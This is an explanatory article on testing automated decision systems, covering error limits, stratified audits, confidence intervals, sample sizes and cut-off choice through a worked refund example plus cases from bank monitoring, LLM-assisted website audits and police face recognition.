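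The shop can't examine every combination. Three levels of harm, two of sensitivity, two of difficulty and four groups of customers make 48 combinations. The 300 high-risk refunds would be spread across 16 of these, an average of about 19 each. It is better to choose in advance a few combinations where there is reason to expect trouble, such as large refunds in languages that were rare in the system's training data.

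### Sampling the rare cases

The shop's staff worked out the right answer for all 10,000 test cases, which is a lot of work. Suppose the system decides another 10,000 refunds on its own over the next few months, again with 8,000 low-risk, 1,700 medium-risk and 300 high-risk, and staff have time to check only 600.

A simple random sample of 600 would contain about 480 low-risk refunds, 102 medium-risk and 18 high-risk, so staff would spend most of their time on £15 refunds. If the system is wrong on 6% of high-risk refunds, three times the limit, a sample of 18 has about a one-in-three chance of containing no mistakes.

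Stratified sampling avoids this. The shop decides how many refunds to check in each segment, here 200, then picks them at random within the segment.

| Segment | Automated refunds | Checked | Found wrong | Error rate | Refunds that each checked one represents | Estimated number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 8,000 | 200 | 2 | 1% | 40 | 80 |
| Medium risk | 1,700 | 200 | 4 | 2% | 8.5 | 34 |
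| High risk | 300 | 200 | 12 | 6% | 1.5 | 18 |
| Total | 10,000 | 600 | 18 | | | 132 |

The error rate in each segment needs no correction. The overall rate does, because the sample contains far more high-risk refunds than the shop normally handles. Dividing 18 by 600 gives 3%, which is much too high. The right calculation weights each segment's error rate by its share of all the automated refunds:

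overall error rate = sum over segments of (refunds in the segment ÷ all refunds) × error rate in the segment

This gives 0.80 × 1% + 0.17 × 2% + 0.03 × 6% = 1.32%, which matches the 132 estimated mistakes in 10,000.

The weights have to come from the refunds the system decided alone, not from all incoming requests. If the system escalates most high-risk refunds, those refunds make up a smaller share of the automated decisions than of all requests.

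Oversampling one segment makes the overall estimate less certain. Each low-risk refund in the sample stands for 40 others, so one more mistake there would raise the overall estimate from 1.32% to 1.72%. A shop that cares mainly about the overall rate should check more low-risk refunds. For a shop that wants to assess each segment separately, the extra high-risk checks are worth the lost precision.

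Reweighting works only if the shop knows how likely each refund was to be sampled. Staff who pick out the strangest receipts may find useful faults, but their findings cannot be turned into an error rate. MAS lists stress tests with unusual inputs separately from comparisons between groups, and the shop should also keep them separate.

### Cases nobody checked

When the system escalates a refund, a staff member decides it, and the shop can compare that decision with the system's proposed answer. When the system decides alone, usually nobody reviews the decision. The shop can therefore use its ordinary records to count needless escalations but not missed ones. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the system's decisions determine which cases get a label.

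Complaints are a poor way to measure the error rate, because few people complain about being paid money they weren't owed. Suppose that 100 of the 132 wrong decisions were payments that the shop should have refused, and 32 were refusals that it should have paid. If half of the wrongly refused customers complain and nobody else does, the shop learns of 16 mistakes in 10,000 decisions. It would estimate its error rate at 0.16%, about an eighth of the true figure. Segments where the system tends to overpay would look especially accurate.

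Escalated cases can't be used to estimate the error rate among the other cases, because they are the ones with low scores. If a system is wrong on 15% of the refunds it escalates, its error rate on the rest may still be far above or far below 2%. Other safeguards can also hide cases from reviewers. AWS recommends an automatic filter that blocks policy violations before human review, so the reviewers' records won't show anything the filter blocks by mistake.

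The remedy is to have people audit some of the automated cases. A random sample from each segment estimates that segment's error rate. Checking extra cases near the cut-off shows what would happen if the shop moved it. For example, suppose 500 of the 8,000 low-risk refunds scored between 0.90 and 0.92. Staff check 100 of these and find nine mistakes. They also check 200 of the other 7,500 and find one.

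| Score | Automated refunds | Checked | Found wrong | Estimated number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.92 | 500 | 100 | 9 | 45 |
| Above 0.92 | 7,500 | 200 | 1 | 37.5 |

The estimated error rate is 82.5 in 8,000, or about 1%. Dividing the ten mistakes by the 300 checks would overstate it at 3.3%, because the audit deliberately oversampled doubtful cases. Raising the cut-off to 0.92 would send 500 more refunds to staff, which would cost £2,500, and prevent about 45 mistakes, saving about £2,250 at £50 each. On these figures, the shop should leave the low-risk cut-off unchanged.

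The shop needs the random sample to catch confident mistakes, which Jones and colleagues found to be common in some groups. An audit of only the cases near the cut-off would miss them.

The auditors need to judge whether each refund decision was right and whether a person should have made it. If they check only the decision, they will miss cases like the injured customer who got the correct refund from a machine. They should also work without seeing the system's answer or score, since it is easy to agree with an answer they have already seen.

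For high-risk refunds, the shop can do the audit before paying by sending a random share of the cases above the cut-off to staff, who decide them as usual. This produces the same labels as a later audit and prevents the mistakes in the sampled cases.

### Testing above and below the line

Banks have a well-developed version of this audit because they must look for money laundering among millions of mostly innocent transactions. A monitoring system raises an alert when a customer's activity crosses a line, such as a certain amount of cash deposited in a month. This line is an escalation threshold on a risk measure. An investigator reviews the alert and may report the customer to the authorities. Activity below the line triggers no review, so those cases have no labels.

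In above-the-line testing, investigators review alerts just over the threshold. If they find almost nothing suspicious, the bank may be able to raise the threshold and save work. In below-the-line testing, the bank reruns past transactions with a lower threshold, samples the additional alerts this produces, and has investigators review them as if they were real. If many turn out to be suspicious, the original threshold is too high.

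The results depend on the segment. Suppose a bank sets its threshold at £20,000 in cash per month and tests the customers who deposited between £15,000 and £20,000. These are 2,700 restaurants and 300 private individuals. Investigators check 100 of each and find nothing suspicious among the restaurants, which normally take a lot of cash, but 12 suspicious individuals. That suggests about 36 missed cases among the 300 individuals. A random sample of 100 from all 3,000 customers would have included about ten individuals and probably one suspicious case, so the bank might have concluded that its threshold was fine.

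New York State's Part 504 regulation on transaction monitoring requires banks to test their systems before and after introducing them, and to keep analysing whether the rules and threshold values are still relevant.

In 2018 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network penalised U.S. Bank, which had capped the number of alerts its monitoring system could produce. The bank's own tests had shown that the cap was causing it to miss large numbers of suspicious transactions, but the bank kept the cap and stopped the tests.

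The escalation threshold should depend on the cases below it, which a cap based on the number of available investigators ignores. A shop could make the same mistake by setting its cut-off to send staff exactly as many refund requests as they can handle.

Below-the-line testing also corrects a weakness in the more familiar method of testing against known cases. MAS gives the example of checking a fraud detection model against known frauds in historical data. This shows how many of those frauds the model catches, but it leaves out frauds that nobody detected.

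Testing just below the threshold can't find criminals who stay far below it, for example by splitting a large sum into many small deposits, so the bank also needs a random sample from further down. Investigators decide only whether activity is suspicious, and the bank often never learns whether the money was criminal, so even a careful test measures the system against expert opinion.

### A test without human labels

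Möller's audit of German health insurance websites had no human labels for comparison. It covered 56,198 pages on 84 websites and parts of websites. Software rules and a cheaper language model picked out 18,215 pages for in-depth review by a language model and gave the other 37,983 a lower priority. The in-depth review produced 35,998 records of passages that might need attention, and the workflow queued 21,452 of them for human review.

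To test the lower-priority group, Möller took 300 of its pages, choosing more from the types likely to contain problems. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found a possible reason for review on 100 of them. This is a below-the-line test with a model in place of investigators.

It shows that lower-priority pages can still have problems, at least according to another model, but it can't show how many pages the workflow missed. Applying the one-in-three rate to all 37,983 pages would give more than 12,600, but Möller warns against this because the sample was not representative. Reweighting could have corrected for the choice of pages if each one's chance of selection were known, but not for the lack of human judgement, because Gemini may have flagged harmless pages and overlooked bad ones.

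For the same reason, the test can't show what share of the problem pages the workflow sends for in-depth review. We also can't tell from the 21,452 queued records how many escalations were needless, because those records were still waiting for human assessment. Software confirmed that the quoted passage appeared on the page for 31,347 of the 35,998 records, but this doesn't show that the passage was wrong.

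Möller acknowledges all of this and presents the results as a list of work to do, not as a count of errors. Specialists would have to read a random sample of the lower-priority pages to estimate how much the workflow misses.

### When labellers disagree

Möller also had two language models, from DeepSeek and Anthropic, assess the same 182 flagged cases. They gave the same label in 75.8% of them. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Given how often each model used each label, two unrelated sets of labels would match 48.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, removes this effect:

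kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.758 − 0.484) ÷ (1 − 0.484), or about 0.53, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Even a kappa of 1 wouldn't prove the labels right. Möller points out that a page and the model reviewing it can both rely on a law that has since changed, and two models can share outdated knowledge.

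Human labels have errors too, and these matter most when the error limit is low. Suppose the system is wrong on 1% of refunds, and the staff who check it are wrong on 2%, independently of the system. Whenever only one of them is wrong, the check records a system error. The measured error rate will be about 3%, so a system that meets the 2% limit will seem to fail. Having two people label each refund separately, with a third deciding when they differ, removes most of this error. It works less well on refunds confusing enough to mislead everyone.

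In sensitive cases, labellers may agree on the facts and still disagree about what should have happened. For example, one may think a machine can be allowed to confirm the cancellation of funeral flowers, while another thinks it never should. Suppose they each review the same 100 sensitive requests that the system handled alone. The first finds two missed escalations and the second finds six, with only one in common. The missed-escalation rate is then 2% by the first labeller's judgement, 6% by the second's, 1% if both have to object, and 7% if one objection is enough.

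Dropping the disputed requests would leave one missed escalation in 94, which looks reassuring only because the hard cases are gone. The shop should keep them, report the range and find out why the labellers differ. Möller set aside for adjudication the 44 cases on which the two models disagreed. AWS recommends recording each reviewer's identity and reasons, which would show whether the disagreement comes from one strict reviewer or from a vague rule. If the rule is vague, more labels won't help. Someone at the shop has to decide how to handle messages from bereaved customers, and a person should answer them until then.

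## What should be measured in each segment, and how many cases does it take?

Once the shop has sorted and labelled its 10,000 refunds, it counts how many the system decided alone in each segment and how many of those decisions were wrong. It then works out a 95% interval, the range of true error rates that fit the count.

| Segment | Test cases | Automated | Coverage | Wrong | Error rate | 95% interval | Verdict on the 2% limit |
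|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 8,000 | 7,200 | 90% | 72 | 1.0% | 0.8% to 1.3% | Within the limit |
| Medium risk | 1,700 | 1,360 | 80% | 34 | 2.5% | 1.8% to 3.5% | Not enough data |
| High risk | 300 | 210 | 70% | 21 | 10% | 6.6% to 14.8% | Over the limit |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,770 | 88% | 127 | 1.4% | 1.2% to 1.7% | Within the limit |

The overall error rate is well within the limit, but the rate in the high-risk segment is five times the limit. High-risk refunds make up only 2.4% of the automated decisions, so their errors barely affect the overall rate. Mistakes cost £50, £250 or £5,000 each, depending on the segment, so the 21 high-risk mistakes account for £105,000 of the £117,100 cost of all 127.

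The medium-risk segment looks slightly over the limit, but a true rate of 1.9% would also fit the data. If the observed rate stayed at 2.5%, the whole interval would be above 2% only after about 3,000 automated medium-risk refunds, more than twice as many as the shop has.

In each segment, the shop should report coverage alongside the error rate and count the needless and missed escalations. Coverage matters because a system can reach almost any error rate by deciding very few cases.

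The high-risk result also means the system is probably overconfident about high-risk refunds. If its scores were calibrated, the average error rate above the cut-off could reach 10% only if every automated refund scored exactly 0.90. The interval extends down to 6.6%, however, so bad luck remains possible. Comparing the errors with the scores themselves is a more sensitive check. If the 210 refunds had an average score of 0.96, for example, calibrated scores would imply about eight errors, and 21 or more would occur in roughly one test in 8,000.

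### Intervals for small counts

The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals. A Wilson interval contains every true rate p that is close enough to the observed rate r, given n cases:

|r − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The more familiar textbook interval uses r instead of p under the square root. That makes little difference with thousands of cases, but it fails when a segment has no observed errors. Then r and the square root are both 0, and the interval shrinks to a single point, which wrongly implies that the system's true error rate in that segment is exactly 0.

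Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of language models whose true accuracy they knew, with between 3 and 100 questions per test, and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the textbook formula for large samples. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals did well, as did Bayesian ones that start by treating every accuracy as equally likely. The "exact" Clopper-Pearson interval, which never falls short of its stated confidence, was wider than necessary.

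Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also settled on the Wilson interval for a single rate of right and wrong answers, based on simulations with 15 to 100 cases. He advises against the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the observed cases, because its intervals were too narrow nearly everywhere. Like the textbook formula, the bootstrap also shows no uncertainty when the shop saw no errors, because every sample drawn from the shop's data will contain none.

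All these intervals assume independent cases. Suppose the 210 high-risk refunds came from 70 business customers with three refunds each, and the system tends to get all of a customer's refunds right or all of them wrong. The shop would have much less information than it would from 210 separate customers. A standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1) × c, where m is the number of cases per customer and c is the correlation between results for the same customer. With m = 3 and c = 0.5, the 210 refunds provide about as much information as 105 independent ones. Bowyer and colleagues found that, with small clustered samples, only a model that included the clusters produced reliable intervals.

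### The average and the margin

The 2% limit applies to the error rate across all automated refunds, while the cost rule applies to the error rate at the cut-off, and the two rates can differ widely. In the earlier audit, about 9% of the low-risk refunds just above the cut-off were wrong, compared with about 1% of all automated low-risk refunds. The cut-off was still right because a review costs a tenth as much as a mistake.

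A shop that looked only at the average error rate might automate refunds that would be cheaper to review. Suppose it lowered the low-risk cut-off to automate another 500 refunds, and the system got 60 of them wrong. The segment would have 132 errors in 7,700 decisions, or 1.7%, which is still under the limit. But the 60 extra errors would cost £3,000, while reviewing all 500 refunds would have cost £2,500.

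Economists call this problem infra-marginality. The average result beyond a threshold depends on both where the threshold is and how far beyond it the cases lie. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, explain it with police searches of cars. In their example, every white driver has either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying something illegal, and every black driver has either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%, whatever their race, so they find something in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of black drivers. The outcome test, a common test for discrimination, compares these success rates and would wrongly indicate that officers use a lower threshold for black drivers.

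The error can also go the other way. Simoiu and colleagues studied 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina. In Raleigh, 16% of searches of black drivers found contraband, against 13% of searches of white drivers, so the outcome test pointed to discrimination against white drivers. The data didn't include how suspicious officers were, so the researchers built a model that uses search rates and find rates to estimate both the search thresholds and the distribution of suspicion. It estimated Raleigh's threshold at 6% for black drivers and 9% for white drivers. By this estimate, officers searched black drivers on weaker suspicion, but more of the black drivers they stopped were at the high end of the suspicion range, which raised the find rate for black drivers.

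This conclusion depends on the model. Different combinations of threshold and spread can produce identical rates of searches and finds, so Simoiu and colleagues had to assume a particular family of curves and some common structure across departments. They acknowledge that it is hard to know for sure which test better describes Raleigh, but they give reasons for preferring theirs. One is that all the methods agreed for Hispanic drivers, who were searched more often than white drivers and with less success.

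The shop has an easier job because it sets the threshold and stores every score, so it can look at the refunds just above 0.90. But there may be very few of them. If 30 high-risk refunds scored between 0.90 and 0.92 and the system got all 30 right, the true error rate in that band could still be as high as 9.5%. The shop can get a steadier estimate by fitting a smooth curve of error against score to all the high-risk refunds and reading off its value at 0.90, but it has to assume the curve's shape.

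The average error rate above the cut-off is sometimes enough to reject a threshold. If errors become rarer as scores rise, the error rate at the cut-off is at least as high as that average. In the high-risk segment the average is 10%, while the cost rule allows only 0.1% at the cut-off, or 2.1% if reviewers are wrong 2% of the time, so the threshold fails either way. A low average would not show that a threshold passes, because the error rate at the cut-off could still be above the limit.

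For the same reason, the shop shouldn't adjust its thresholds merely to give every segment the same average. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives an example using court data from Broward County, Florida. Suppose the best policy is to detain defendants before trial if their risk of violent reoffending is at least 25%. Among defendants who would not reoffend, this policy detains a larger share of the black defendants than of the white ones, because estimated risk is distributed differently in the two groups. Among policies that equalise those shares, the best one sets the threshold at 17% for black defendants and 31% for white defendants. Courts would then detain some black defendants whose risk is too low to justify it and release some white defendants whose risk is too high. The risk estimates are based on arrests, an imperfect record of reoffending, but the same reasoning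 would apply with perfect records.

### Error plotted against coverage

The shop can't tell from the results at 0.90 what another cut-off would do, so it can draw a curve of error against coverage for each segment. It sorts the segment's refunds from highest score to lowest and goes down the list. After each refund, it calculates the share of the segment covered so far and the share of those refunds the system got wrong.

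Take a segment of ten refunds. Going down the list, the system gets four right, one wrong, three right and two wrong.

| Refunds decided alone | Coverage | Wrong so far | Error rate | Wrong as a share of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 8 | 80% | 1 | 12.5% | 10% |
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% | 30% |

One confident mistake raises the error rate to 20%, and the rate then falls as correct answers accumulate. With so few cases, the left end of the curve is mostly noise. Jones and colleagues give the same warning about their curves at low coverage.

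The last column shows generalised risk, the share of all incoming cases that the system decides wrongly without a person. In the shop's high-risk segment it is 21 in 300, or 7%. It never falls as coverage rises. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) recommends it for comparing systems over the whole curve, because a few confident mistakes can dominate the usual measure, the area under the ordinary error curve. Generalised risk can't replace the error rate in a test against a limit, because a system could lower it by escalating almost everything while still getting a tenth of its own decisions wrong.

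Jones and colleagues plot every group against overall coverage, so that each position along the horizontal axis corresponds to one shared cut-off. If each segment were plotted against its own coverage, comparing the curves at 80% would compare two different cut-offs, because the same cut-off gives 90% coverage in the low-risk segment and 70% in the high-risk one. A second chart shows each group's own coverage. In the shop's version of the first chart, the 0.90 cut-off is a vertical line at 88% overall coverage, which meets the three curves at 1%, 2.5% and 10%.

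Drawing the right-hand part of each curve also requires labels for the escalated refunds, which the shop has in this test. If it had audited only automated decisions, it could see the effect of a stricter cut-off but not of a looser one.

### How many cases a pass takes

The smallest sample that can show an error rate below the limit is one with no errors at all. If the true error rate is p, the chance that the system gets n independent refunds right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The shop wants this chance to be at most 5% when p is exactly at the limit, so that a system at or over the limit would rarely produce such a clean record. It therefore needs

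(1 − limit)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which rearranges to

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − limit)

| Error limit | Automated cases needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For small limits, the number of cases needed is about 3 divided by the limit, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. After n cases without an error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, or 6% after 50 cases.

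To show an error rate below 2%, the shop needs 236 cases if it finds one error, 313 if it finds two and 386 if it finds three. These figures come from the exact binomial calculation behind the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is safer here than Wilson's approximation because the error counts are low.

The calculation allows a 5% chance of wrongly passing a system that is exactly at the limit. The two-sided intervals in the results table allow only about 2.5%, because they also account for error in the other direction. By that standard, the shop would need 183 clean cases with the exact method or 189 with Wilson's. Before the test, it should decide which standard to use.

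A good system may still fail a small test. If the true error rate is 1%, half the limit, the system has only a 22% chance of getting 149 refunds right in a row. With 1,000 cases, the shop could accept up to 12 errors, and the same system would pass about 79% of the time. The closer a system's error rate is to the limit, the more cases the shop needs to tell which side it is on.

For the most expensive mistakes, a sufficient test may be too large to run. The cost rule allows an error rate of 0.1% in high-risk refunds when reviewers are always right. Showing that even the average error rate is below 0.1% would take 2,995 automated high-risk refunds with no errors. The shop automates 210 high-risk refunds in every 10,000 requests, so it would have to label the high-risk cases from more than 140,000 requests. A test of ordinary size can show that the system is unfit for these refunds, as this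 one did, but not that it is fit.

A language model can label extra cases cheaply. Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses a random sample of human labels to correct the model's. Without that correction, adding the model's labels to the human ones would shrink the confidence interval as if every model label were correct. Suppose a model checks 2,000 automated refunds and marks 3% as wrong. Staff check a random 200 of them and mark 6% as wrong, while the model marked 4% of the same 200. In its simplest form, the method adds the two-point difference to the model's 3% and estimates an error rate of 5%.

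The gain depends on how closely the model's labels follow the staff's. If ρ is the correlation between them, the human labels are worth roughly

1 ÷ (1 − ρ² × (1 − human labels ÷ all cases))

times their number. With ρ² = 0.4, the 200 human labels do the work of about 312, which saves the shop about a third of the labelling. With ρ² = 0.8, they do the work of about 714, which saves nearly three-quarters. Arawjo suggests 0.4 as the lowest value at which the method is worth the effort, and considers a model below 0.2 too poor to use. His software also refuses to report results from fewer than 15 human labels, however good the model is.

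### Failing to find a difference

Finding no statistically significant difference between two groups doesn't show that the system treats them equally, though testers often report it that way. Suppose the system gets four of 200 refunds wrong (2%) when customers write in English and three of 50 wrong (6%) when they write in another language. The difference is not statistically significant, but its 95% interval runs from about −1 to +14 percentage points. The data are therefore compatible both with equal error rates and with a rate 14 points higher for the second group.

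Bowyer and colleagues explain that a significance test and an interval contain the same information, because a difference is significant at the 5% level exactly when the matching 95% interval excludes zero. An interval that includes zero may also include many other values, and it gets wider with fewer cases. A tester who collects few cases is therefore more likely to find no significant difference, even if a real one exists.

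The same mistake is possible with an error limit. If the shop approved every segment whose error rate was not significantly over 2%, it would approve the medium-risk segment. It would also approve a segment with one error in ten refunds, whose Wilson interval runs from 1.8% to 40%.

An equivalence test assumes that the groups differ until the data show that they are close enough. The shop first decides how large a difference it could tolerate, say two percentage points either way. It then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and declares the groups equivalent only if the whole interval is between −2 and +2. (The interval is 90% because the test combines two one-sided tests at 5%, one for each direction.) With 20 errors in 1,000 refunds in each language group, the interval would run from about −1 to +1, and the groups would pass. The earlier samples of 200 and 50 would be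 far too small to pass.

If both groups have a true error rate of 2%, a test with a two-percentage-point margin needs about 840 automated cases per group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. Halving the margin quadruples this to about 3,360. If the shop only wants to rule out that the second group does worse, it can drop one of the two tests and needs only about 610 cases per group. The shop has to fix the margin in advance, for the same reason as the error limit. Tests of police face recognition in Essex have conflicted on whether the system treats groups equally.

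Two groups with equal average error rates may still differ at the cut-off, so an equivalence test on the averages doesn't show that the same threshold suits both.

### Testing many segments at once

If the shop tests three segments that are all exactly at the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 14% chance that at least one will pass, and the chance grows with every segment added. The Šidák correction brings the overall chance back to 5% by using a stricter level for each of m independent tests:

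level for each test = 1 − 0.95^(1/m)

This gives about 1.7% for three segments and 0.26% for 20. Showing an error rate below 2% takes 149 clean cases with one segment, 202 in each of three segments, and 296 in each of 20. The increase per segment is moderate, but the total rises from 149 cases for one segment to 5,920 for 20.

Arawjo recommends Šidák's method for intervals. For significance tests, he prefers methods that apply the strictest standard to the most extreme result and then relax it for the rest. One of these, Romano-Wolf, also estimates from the data how strongly the comparisons are related, which avoids overcorrecting when they share many of the same cases. He advises using Romano-Wolf only with at least 30 cases. His simulations compared AI systems on the same questions, but overlapping segments, such as "high risk" and "not in English", create the same kind of dependence.

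Whether the shop needs a correction for multiple tests depends on what it wants to claim. It doesn't need one if it will approve the system only when every segment passes. A segment at or over the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing, so a system with such a segment has at most a 5% chance of being approved. But this rule also makes good systems more likely to be rejected. If each of three segments has an 80% chance of passing, all three will pass only 51% of the time. The shop should correct if it switches on automation segment by segment and wants at most a 5% chance of approving any bad segment. It should also correct if it searches many segments for problems and plans to act on the worst result.

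In the refund test, the low-risk segment is still within the limit after the correction, the high-risk segment is still over it, and the medium-risk segment still lacks data.

### Steadier estimates for small segments

Suppose the shop divides its low-risk refunds into 40 types of product and ranks them by error rate. The types with the fewest refunds will tend to fill both ends of the list, because one mistake in ten refunds makes 10% and no mistakes in ten makes 0%. Partial pooling corrects this by pulling each estimate towards the average of the group, and pulling harder where there is less data. A simple version adds some imaginary average cases to each segment:

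pooled estimate = (errors + k × average rate) ÷ (cases + k)

With an average rate of 1% and k = 100, the calculation adds one error and 100 cases to each type.

| Errors and cases | Observed rate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in 10 | 0% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 1.8% |
| 100 in 1,000 | 10% | 9.2% |

The shop has little reason to worry about the product with one error in ten, but the one with 100 errors in 1,000 plainly has a problem. O'Neill and Costello's formula, (K + 1) ÷ (N + 2), has the same form but moves the estimates for small groups towards 50% instead of the average.

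The value of k should be large if all products have nearly the same true error rate, and small if the rates vary widely. A hierarchical model uses the data to estimate how much they vary. Simoiu and colleagues used one for police departments in North Carolina. When a department had stopped few drivers of a given race, the model pulled its estimates for those drivers towards the state average.

Pooling makes sense only for segments that the shop has reason to think are similar. Pulling the high-risk error rate towards the overall 1.4% with k = 500 would lower the estimate from 10% to 3.9% and hide much of the test's most important finding. The shop also shouldn't pass a segment on the basis of a pooled estimate. A product with no errors in ten refunds has a pooled estimate of 0.9%, below the 2% limit, but nearly all the evidence for that figure comes from other products. The shop can use pooling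 to decide which segments to examine next, and then test those on their own cases.

### Tuning and testing on the same cases

If the shop raises the cut-off after seeing the high-risk results, it can't use the same 300 refunds to prove that the new cut-off works. Unless the highest-scoring refund is wrong, every list has a cut-off with no errors above it, however bad the system is. In the list of ten refunds above, a cut-off between the fourth and fifth gives four automated decisions and no errors. The zero-error rule doesn't apply here because it assumes that the shop chose the cut-off without looking at the mistakes.

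Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tuned their cut-offs this way in *An explainable dual-modal diagnostic model for coronary artery disease*. Their system uses photographs of the tongue and face to detect narrowed heart arteries. They trained it on patients at one hospital site and tested it on 200 patients at another, half of whom had the disease. That part of the design was sound, but they then split the 200 patients by high blood pressure, diabetes and sex, and picked the cut-off for each subgroup that maximised the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). They reported how well these cut-offs worked on the same patients they had used to choose them.

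The smallest subgroup was 52 patients with diabetes. At the chosen cut-off of 0.509, the system caught 26 of 29 ill patients (89.7% sensitivity) and cleared 21 of 23 healthy ones (91.3% specificity). One more false alarm would have lowered the specificity by more than four points. Even if the cut-off had not been tuned, 21 out of 23 would be compatible with a true specificity anywhere from 73% to 98%.

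Among the 106 patients with high blood pressure, raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.57 increased specificity from 82.1% to 87.2% and reduced sensitivity from 82.1% to 79.1%. The system cleared two more healthy people and missed two more ill ones, so it made 19 mistakes at either cut-off. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that simple adjustments "can effectively optimize performance". They name the small dataset as a limitation but don't mention that they tuned and tested the cut-off on the same patients.

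The subgroup cut-offs ranged from 0.392 for patients without diabetes to 0.57 for those with high blood pressure. Some of this variation may be real, but another 200 patients would probably have produced different cut-offs. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) warn in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* that cut-offs chosen from data vary from sample to sample and often do worse on new patients, especially when the sample is small.

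Wynants and colleagues also object that a purely statistical criterion hides an assumption about how bad each kind of error is. In their example, a model estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The cut-off that minimises the number of wrong classifications is 31%, which gives a missed cancer the same weight as a false alarm. If catching a cancer is worth 16 unnecessary operations, the cut-off should be 1 ÷ (1 + 16), or about 6%. Lowering the cut-off from 31% to 6% raises the share of cancers caught from 88% to 98%, but reduces the share of benign tumours correctly cleared from 85% to 61%. They advise researchers to report results at several plausible cut-offs and to choose one only after validating the model.

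The usual remedy is to choose the cut-off on one set of cases and test it on another, but in the high-risk segment this leaves few cases for the test. If the shop set aside half of its 300 refunds for the final test, a cut-off with 70% coverage would leave about 105 automated decisions. Even with no errors among them, the true error rate could be as high as 2.8%. Conformal risk control, a method for choosing the cut-off from labelled cases, also requires a minimum sample size. The shop would do better to use all 300 refunds to choose a stricter cut-off and then collect new ones to test it. If the new cut-off gave 50% coverage, the shop would need 298 new high-risk refunds to get 149 automated decisions, and about that many arrive in the next 10,000 requests. Staff would have to decide all of these refunds until the test was complete, which would also supply the labels.

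## What did tests of police face recognition find about a single threshold?

British police use software that compares faces with stored photos and scores each possible match. Matches above a cut-off go to an officer, and the software drops the rest. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, tested products from several suppliers on largely the same group of volunteers. In its tests of NEC, Cognitec and Corsight software, low cut-offs produced far more false matches for Black volunteers than for white ones. Higher cut-offs reduced the difference or made it too small for the test to detect, but the software missed more of the people it was meant to find.

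### From match score to officer

In live face recognition, the software compares passers-by with a watchlist and alerts an officer when a match score reaches the cut-off. The officer decides whether the alert is reasonable, then whether to approach the person, according to a document published by the UK Parliament. The cut-off is therefore an escalation threshold, with high scores escalated as in the fraud filter. A false alert is a needless escalation, and a failure to flag a wanted person is a missed one.

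Police must immediately delete the biometric data of anyone the system doesn't match. This protects the public, but police then can't audit the people below the cut-off the way the shop can audit its refunds. POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 (99.5%) were true, at a threshold of 0.6. That figure doesn't show how many wanted people walked past without triggering an alert. To measure that, testers have to put volunteers on the watchlist.

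The tests below report two rates. The detection rate is the share of people on the watchlist whom the software correctly matches as they pass. The false positive rate is the share of people not on the watchlist whom it wrongly matches to someone who is. The automated error rate differs from both because it depends on how many people in the crowd are on the watchlist.

### NEC's software in London and Cardiff

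*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) tested NEC's Neoface V4 for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. In July and August 2022, 405 volunteers walked past the cameras about 4,000 times at five real police deployments. Most were extras from acting agencies, and some were police cadets. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) saved the video and later ran it through the software with the volunteers on the watchlist to measure detection, and with them off it to measure false positives.

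The watchlist also held about 178,000 custody photos, in roughly equal numbers for Asian, Black and white men and women. That was more than ten times the size of any list police had used, but a longer list produces more false matches to study. Mansfield then scales the rates down, so a false positive rate of 0.30% in the test becomes about 0.017%, or one in 6,000, with a watchlist of 10,000.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | Asian volunteers falsely matched | Black volunteers falsely matched | White volunteers falsely matched |
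|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.60, accepting poorer views of faces | 89% | 0.30% | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 8 | 22 | 3 |

At a threshold of 0.56, the software falsely matched 20% of the Black volunteers at least once, compared with 8% of the Asian volunteers and 2% of the white ones. Mansfield found a statistically significant imbalance at 0.58 and 0.56 but none at 0.60 or above, and recommended that police use 0.60 or higher where possible.

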